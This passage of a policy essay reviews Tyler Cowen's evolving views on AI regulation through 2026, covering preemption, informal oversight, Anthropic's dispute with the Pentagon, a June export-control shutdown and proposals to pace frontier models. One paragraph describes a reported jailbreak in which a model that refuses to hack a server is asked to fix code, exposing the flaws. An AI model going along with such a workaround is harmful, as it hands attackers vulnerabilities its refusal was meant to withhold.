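The new administration sounded much like Cowen. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to curb AI's risks. In May, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years (Fortune, 2025). The clause was an extreme form of federal preemption, the overriding of state law by national law. It would have removed state rules without supplying the coordinated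 federal ones that Cowen had predicted. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, objected that the ban came when Congress seemed unable to act itself. The Senate defeated the clause in July, but the administration's AI Action Plan, released the same month, endorsed a more limited version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Ball was by then in the White House. The plan's named authors were Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, but Ball was the primary staff drafter, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. (He joined OpenAI in 2026 to build a team on frontier policy.) In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, Ball describes steps that agencies could take with their existing money and legal powers to remove red tape, build infrastructure, promote American AI among allies and keep adversaries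 from misusing it.

The plan was less hostile to oversight than Vance's speech. It called for tighter enforcement of chip controls, including ways to verify where chips are, and more screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by much of this, but he asked how the government would ensure it tested models before release and what it would do if it found a risk. The plan did not mention existential risk or AGI.

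On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time by executive order. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, describes it as an attempt to block a "patchwork" of state rules. When Cowen mentioned the order in March 2026, he said only that it had limited regulation by the states. The order may have discouraged some legislators, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and California's SB 53 came into force a few weeks after Trump signed it.

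Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that he preferred Trump's AI policies overall to what he thought the Democrats would have done. He liked the push to use AI inside government, though he had seen no gains from it yet. He also approved of some of the administration's work on energy, where he thinks China's advantage could make up for its weaker models. He was scathing about most other things. He said the government was losing scientific talent and was making it harder for new companies to work with it by demanding political loyalty from contractors. He gave the example of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said, "We might blow that." Eight days later, the government's dispute with Anthropic became a public fight.

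### Soft regulation

Cowen used the fight to describe how he thought Washington had been overseeing AI all along. In *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, a Marginal Revolution post excerpting his March 2026 Free Press column, he acknowledges that Congress has not explicitly regulated the models themselves, though older liability laws and the laws of a few states still apply. He says the country also has an "off the books" system of soft regulation.

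Informal oversight relies on an implicit threat of stricter rules. The major AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. If the officials saw something alarming in a new product, they would tell the president and Congress, and stricter formal rules would probably follow. The companies know this, so they take care to show products that look reasonably safe. The officials never formally approve a model but keep the right to object later, an arrangement Cowen calls "creative ambiguity".

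Cowen prefers informal oversight to a statute partly because he thinks security officials understand AI better than Congress, which he says is not up to the job. He also values speed, arguing that a law passed in 2024 would now be badly out of date because few outsiders then worried about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and agents were the main concern by March 2026. As for results, AI had kept advancing and America had stayed ahead of China, with no major catastrophe and a manageable burden on the companies.

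The point about outdated laws is fair for rules that name a technology or specify a number, but weaker for a general duty of care. SB 1047, for example, already covered damage from a model acting on its own. The record of results is also weaker evidence than Cowen suggests. A few years without a catastrophe could mean that soft regulation worked or that models were not yet capable of causing one. The passage on Marginal Revolution includes no example of a company changing or withholding a product because it feared what officials might tell Congress.

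Cowen's reliance on security officials to restrain American AI companies is also a problem, because those officials most wanted the same companies' models to be strong. Three years earlier, he had written that security officials put defeating foreign adversaries first. He may be right that they know more than members of Congress, but if his account of their motives is correct, they have good reason to overlook risks when China seems close behind.

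Cowen did not expect the arrangement to last. He wrote that sooner or later somebody demands a formal answer about what is allowed, the ambiguity ends, and lawyers and Congress get involved. He thought the quarrel between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had brought this closer.

### Anthropic and Hegseth

The quarrel was over a contract, and Ball described its history to Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the Defense Department use Claude in classified work, including intelligence analysis and combat operations. The contract ruled out some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find, track and kill people with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 and kept those limits. That autumn Emil Michael, an under secretary, decided the restrictions were too onerous and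 set out to renegotiate them. Anthropic made some concessions, but none on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Washington usually keeps for companies such as China's Huawei. He could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. In his statement, which Peacock (2026) reposted in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, he insisted on "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude, though it was unclear at first whether the ban covered all their work or only their work for the department. The formal letter came on 4 March. Anthropic replied that the designation was narrow and need not affect most customers, in a response that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously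 Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

Hegseth's promise to stay within the law offered less protection than it seemed. Ball explained to Mounk that the government generally needs a warrant to tap an American's phone, but it can often buy personal data from commercial vendors, and analysing that data does not count as surveillance under the relevant laws. Until recently the cost of analysts protected most people, since nobody would pay an expert to track an ordinary family. AI agents make that work almost free, so practices that were tolerable when they were expensive could become mass surveillance without any change in the law.

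Cowen took no side in the passage he posted. "No matter 'whose side you take,'" he wrote, the parties should have settled the matter behind closed doors. He sits on the Economic Advisory Board of one of the parties, Anthropic, as he tells readers in a later column, *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

His wish for privacy is the least convincing part of his account. If the two sides had settled quietly, the public might never have learned that the department wanted the limits on surveillance removed, or whether it had succeeded. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers why the Pentagon had not simply used the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate. One likely reason was that it would look authoritarian. The post replies that having to look authoritarian in order to force unwilling scientists to help spy on citizens is "the system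 functioning as intended". Secrecy makes sense for some things, such as the details of how a model could help make a weapon, but much less for the terms on which a government may watch its own people.

The case also doesn't fit neatly with Cowen's description of soft regulation, in which officials use the threat of formal rules to make companies more careful. Here a department used the threat of losing business to make a company less careful, or at least to remove limits that the company thought necessary. Officials can use informal pressure for whatever purpose they have. Even a foolish statute states its purpose, and a company can ask a court whether an official has gone beyond the statute. Cowen says that soft regulation is not anti-democratic because it operates within rules that Congress and the agencies have made. That answers the charge that it is illegal, but not the problem that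 voters may not know whom to blame when officials miss a danger or bully a company.

The designation soon raised the legal questions Cowen had expected. By 2 March, Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk*, were discussing the court challenges it might face. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, argued that the dispute proved the country needed a national policy, especially for military uses. He wanted the government to identify the risks of new technologies and plan for the catastrophic ones. Cowen agreed that legislation would probably come, but he regretted it.

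Critics also disagree with Cowen about whether the informal system restrains anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) finds that the race among the companies and the race between the superpowers are not "in any meaningful sense regulated", and that only money and physics hold them back. Later events partly supported Cowen. When the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model later in 2026, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Washington could therefore influence a leading company without a law, as Cowen had said. But it improvised, and Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Cowen had opposed licensing since 2023,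 and an unwritten version leaves a company even less sure what officials require.

### The arms-race column

The Free Press published Cowen's next column on the subject, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", on 15 March. Its opening summary says that the government may be tempted to slow AI development but that America's enemies won't slow down. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen was answering Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on new AI data centres, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, his opponent in 2023. Aschenbrenner had since predicted that AI companies would become part of a government-led national security project, and that the government might even nationalize them.

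Cowen objects to nationalization mostly on practical grounds. The government built the atomic bomb from the top down, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. The best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. He thinks putting the work under bureaucratic procurement would ruin the companies and let competitors take the lead. He accepts that AI will help with cyberattacks, surveillance and the design of bioweapons. But he thinks military technology races are a permanent feature of modern history, and that space weapons and hypersonic missiles would have posed comparable threats without AI.

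This is a good argument against nationalization but a weaker one against safety rules, which don't require researchers to work for the government. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the assumption that a country becomes safer by removing whatever might slow it down. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger regulation. Cowen expects any American lead over China to be short, which gives Abiri's argument some support.

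In the column's ending, which he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race*, Cowen writes that the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself," rather than anything from the AI companies. He means the United States. He cites the Vietnam War as the least controversial proof that his country is not always a force for good, and he fears that it may behave worse if AI lets it act without constraint. In February he had told Sullivan and Finer that America does little with its temporary advantages, at least against countries with nuclear weapons, which Vietnam did not have.

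His remedy mixes outlooks that he admits are not entirely consistent. He wants fast technological progress under capitalism and sober military procurement, together with "a dash" of the New Left and libertarian anti-war thinking of the 1960s and '70s. That thinking might make voters and officials more suspicious of how the government uses AI, but people also need a way to act on that suspicion. Anthropic's contract provided one by denying the most powerful government in the world two uses of a leading model. Cowen had just named that government as the biggest risk, yet he had wanted the dispute over the contract settled in private.

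## Federal rules and calls for a slowdown since April 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned one customer's contract. In June 2026 the Trump administration went much further, and the public could not use the company's strongest models for about two weeks.

Early that month the president signed an executive order on frontier models. According to a Washington Post editorial excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026), the order created a voluntary review, with an explicit promise that nothing in it would lead to licensing or preclearance. Some people who usually dislike AI laws could accept that. A long-standing critic of overregulation wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, that the order promoted AI development while taking account of its effect on security.

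### The June shutdown

About ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the government placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls. Mowshowitz reports in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone.

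Officials cited a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz describes it as little more than giving Fable some code and asking for a fix. Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would repair security flaws, and an attacker could work backwards from the repair to the flaw. Amazon had reported this to the government. Two models that stayed on sale, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same flaws. Officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and complained afterwards that he had not taken the problem seriously enough. They wanted the jailbreak fixed before Fable came back, which Mowshowitz thought impossible because a model that can write secure code can also recognize insecure code. Anthropic denied that anyone had jailbroken the model.

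In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen called the shutdown "the kind of move that could cripple AI progress" in America and elsewhere. He was most worried about foreign customers. In the passages Cafe Hayek reprints, he predicted that some countries would delay using AI and others would move closer to China. He gave East Africa as an example, since China already has strong commercial ties there and a reputation for not interfering. Many buyers would choose open models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. The best open models are Chinese, so these buyers would depend on China for servicing and upgrades, and would usually get a worse product.

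The controls were lifted at the end of June, but some of what Cowen feared had already begun. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, found that customers, especially in Europe, now wanted a backup, and that many more American companies were talking about open models. Kahn also wrote that the United States was running "essentially a licensing regime" while officially denying it, under opaque rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went. Ball had said something similar about the White House and Mythos.

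Cowen blamed the government's failure to reach an agreement with Anthropic. But in March he had praised soft regulation for leaving officials free to object later, and in June they did. A company that had passed a published test would at least have known what it had to fix. A statute doesn't guarantee that either. The Commerce Department was using a formal legal power, and a law that leaves officials this much discretion gives a company as little warning as an unwritten understanding. Kahn reports that by July the government was working with the leading laboratories on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A laboratory that met them could reasonably expect officials not to object to a release.

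### The July statement

Cowen signed a short statement on AI and the economy that a group of economists published on 13 July. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organizers and lists more than 200 signers, including sixteen Nobel laureates.

Henderson quotes the statement's three propositions in *This Is Something*. The first is that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand what is happening and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI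 towards complementing people.

Some of Cowen's usual allies were dismayed. Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, suggested thinking slightly less of every economist who had signed, and asked how Cowen could have signed when any libertarian could see that the effort would not end well. He guessed that the reason was "mood affiliation", Cowen's term for choosing a mood first and then finding views to match it. A commenter on Kling's post said that Tabarrok had signed too.

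The economist John Cochrane argued against the statement on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks anyone who wants to regulate should first identify a market failure, then show that a rule would fix it, and then consider how the rule might fail. He saw none of this in the statement. He also found it absurd to admit not knowing what AI will do and then call for steering it immediately. He said that past technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, that American unemployment was 4.1 per cent, and that governments could respond to trouble when they saw it. He asked who would decide what "benefits society", and expected it to be a bureaucracy captured by some political movement.

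Cochrane is persuasive about jobs. A worker who loses a job to a cheaper method suffers a real loss, but economists do not normally call that a market failure. He is less persuasive about AI in general. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the model, which is a textbook market failure. Cochrane replied to such dangers by saying that aeroplanes were dangerous at first too, and that nobody told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. The comparison is imperfect because early aeroplanes mostly endangered the people in them.

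He also objected to making companies submit models for approval, a requirement that at least two of the signers favoured, according to his host. Because chatbots pass on knowledge, he expects a regulator with that power to use it for censorship, starting by asking the model who won the 2020 election. His fear is reasonable after what happened to Anthropic, and it is a good reason to limit any official test to narrow matters such as weapons and hacking.

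The statement proposes no agency or licence, so Cowen could sign it without giving up his opposition to either. He had already urged medical regulators in 2023 to start revising their rules. The call to steer is harder to fit with his views, because it assumes that somebody knows which way to go, and he has argued since 2023 that nobody does.

Cowen raised this difficulty himself two days later, when he recorded an interview with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who had also signed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Cowen asks what Acemoglu's call for "pro-worker AI" would mean as regulation. He asks whether an official would inspect how the payments company Stripe, or Cowen's own Mercatus Center, uses AI, and approve it only if it helped the workers. Acemoglu says he has never wanted such a regulator and would rather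 change what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role. If steering AI means only that, Cowen conceded very little by signing.

His forecast in the interview is also far milder than the statement. He expects AI to add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s, and says he rejects "the crazy utopian or dystopian estimates". An extra half point a year would not outdo the Industrial Revolution within a few years. The statement says only that AI "could" do so, and a person may sign a warning about something he thinks unlikely. Still, the urgency in its title comes from the scenario Cowen finds hard to believe.

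Cowen and Acemoglu disagreed more sharply about open models. Acemoglu worries that AI concentrates power. Cowen replied that many large American companies already use open models, often Chinese ones, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best. He thought "the yanking of Fable 5" had made everyone more eager to diversify the models they rely on. He also expected most of the gains to go to users, as they had with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu put the chance of something like this at about 30 per cent, and Cowen asked why it was not 95. Acemoglu answered that if no company or country could win outright, America and China should be collaborating on everything.

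That reply is awkward for anyone who values an American lead. A month earlier, Cowen had described a shift to Chinese open models as a big geopolitical loss for America, and now he cited the same models as a reason not to worry about concentrated power. Both can be true, since what is bad for Washington may be good for users. But cheap open models are reassuring only if they are safe to spread, and their safeguards are easy to remove. Kahn thinks an open model will probably match Mythos at autonomous hacking within months. If open models do follow nine months behind, whatever a frontier model can do for an attacker will be available to every attacker after that delay.

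### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei (2026) made the most prominent case yet for deliberately slowing the development of the strongest models so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but the speed of progress since about the summer had helped convince him that investing in safety was no longer enough. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast.

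Unlike the signers of the 2023 pause letter, Amodei was running one of the companies that would have to slow down, and the heads of two rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but did not want Amodei to manage it. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Economists who worry about regulatory capture share this suspicion, because a company that is ahead has the most to gain from a rule that slows everyone down.

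Amodei's second essay, in November, gave legislators a larger role. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its five principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Developers would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories with much the same access as employees. A speed limit would keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and the fifth principle is pacing itself. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He wanted government to be able to block risky training but opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

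The plan's wait of 60 to 90 days ends automatically, so it avoids Cowen's best objection to the 2023 letter, that the letter set no test for resuming work. The wait would also do less harm than he once feared if even a large American lead would last only two or three years, as he estimated in February. A single 90-day wait would use up about an eighth of a two-year lead, although the waits would add up if a new generation of models arrived every few months. But the power to block training is licensing in the sense that Cowen has opposed since 2023, and after June nobody could assume that officials would use that power carefully.

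In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (19 September), Tabarrok reprints a long passage by Scott Aaronson, who had supported SB 1047. Aaronson writes that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence begins to transform everything, has already started. He says that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and dozens of other long-open questions in mathematics, and that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove another theorem. He also writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. Tabarrok adds no comment, so the post shows only that he thought the passage worth reading.

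The passage bears on Tabarrok's 2023 demand for evidence of danger before any restriction. Aaronson says that people no longer have to trust arguments about the future, only the front page. He is right about how powerful AI has become, but solving Navier–Stokes does not show that a model will escape control or help a terrorist. Someone who was waiting for evidence of harm could accept all of Aaronson's news and still not have that evidence.

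### Investing in doom

Cowen complained in 2023 that AI pessimists seldom put money behind their fears. In September 2026 he was still asking them for evidence of this kind, challenging them to name investments that fitted their forecasts.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy. They had told him to buy shares in chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommended options that pay out if the stock market rises very fast. They believe that AI will become transformative and that there is some chance it will then kill everyone. The risk to human life matters most for policy, but the expectation that AI will be transformative dominates an investment decision.

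Suppose an optimist is sure that AI shares will triple, while a pessimist gives that a 90 per cent chance and human extinction the other 10. Both would buy the shares, although one wants strict regulation and the other wants none, because the shares triple in every future the pessimist survives. A bet against the market would pay only if humanity went extinct, when nobody could collect. The pessimist could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but so could an optimist who expected to be rich soon. Yglesias admits that it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

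The reply works for extinction but not for smaller disasters. Markets would survive a ruinous cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, and anyone who had bet on the disaster could collect, so Cowen's challenge is fair in these cases. A Marginal Revolution post from early September considers such a case, using forecasts for cyberinsurance. American cybersecurity costs are between $100 billion and $300 billion by Claude's estimate, and on these forecasts they would rise by about 13 per cent a year, nearly doubling in five years. The post describes such sums as very high but "not the end of life as we know it".

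Figures like these are a useful check on claims that cybercrime is about to bring down the economy. They are less informative about rare catastrophes, because insurers cap their payouts and the size of their market is a poor guide to an attack too big for them to cover. Prices are also a weak test of whether a precaution is worth taking. A 2 per cent chance of a disaster would hardly move most share prices but could easily justify an annual audit.

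### Regulating too little now and too much later

In a post on 22 October, Cowen gave a different reason for keeping the rules light. According to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), he believes that much of the American economy ends up overregulated once rules arrive, and he expects the same for AI. He therefore considers too little regulation tolerable for now, because overregulation, he wrote, would have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger." EconoTimes notes that he gave no data and did not say how much regulation would be too much.

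Taken literally, Cowen's argument fails. If the rules are too weak for ten years and too strict for the next ten, they may be about right on average, but both mistakes harm people, and the later strictness does not undo the earlier harm. The light rules are justified only if the benefits of the lax years, such as faster medical research, outweigh the harm done in those same years. In that case, light rules were right from the start and do not need later overregulation to justify them.

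The other condition is that people can undo the early harm. A customer can get back money lost to a chatbot's bad tax advice, but nobody can recall a pathogen or the published weights of a model that helps to make one. "Decades, maybe centuries" also assumes that society will come through the lax period in good enough shape to overregulate, which the pessimists dispute.

Tabarrok had published a better argument for early leniency six weeks before, though it was about nuclear power, not AI. In *No Doing, No Learning* (2026), he writes that the construction costs of early American demonstration reactors fell by 81 per cent between 1954 and 1968, as builders learned from experience. For reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, costs rose by 187 per cent, and a 1971 court decision and the reaction to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made matters worse. He cites Peter Lang's estimate that, if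 the earlier trends had continued, nuclear power would have cost about a tenth as much by 2015 and could have prevented up to 9.5 million early deaths. Tabarrok finds that number staggering even if it is divided by four.

His example supports Cowen's preference but undermines Cowen's reasoning. It suggests that strict rules do the most damage early, while an industry is still learning, which is a good reason to regulate lightly at first. But it also shows that later policy can't make up for earlier mistakes, because sensible reactor regulation in America from now on won't bring back the people who died from dirtier power. The same is true of people who die because a government was too lax.

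Cowen's case for waiting depends on rules being harder to repeal than the harms of AI are to repair. He has argued since the pause letter that temporary measures become permanent, and American regulation has many examples. AI rules, which have a short history, have so far supported him less. Trump revoked Biden's order after fifteen months. In July 2026 the European Union postponed parts of its AI Act before they had taken effect, and EconoTimes gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028.

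Even under light regulation, courts can make companies pay for harm afterwards. The finance professor Craig Pirrong, in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's tests for choosing between liability and rules that prevent harm in advance, and thinks that together they favour liability. One test is who knows more about the danger, which favours liability because AI companies know far more about their models than any regulator does. But another is whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause. A company that would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone has too little reason to be careful. Anthropic or OpenAI could probably pay for a $500 million cyberattack, the smallest that SB 1047 covered, but neither could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make up for weak rules on pandemic risk.
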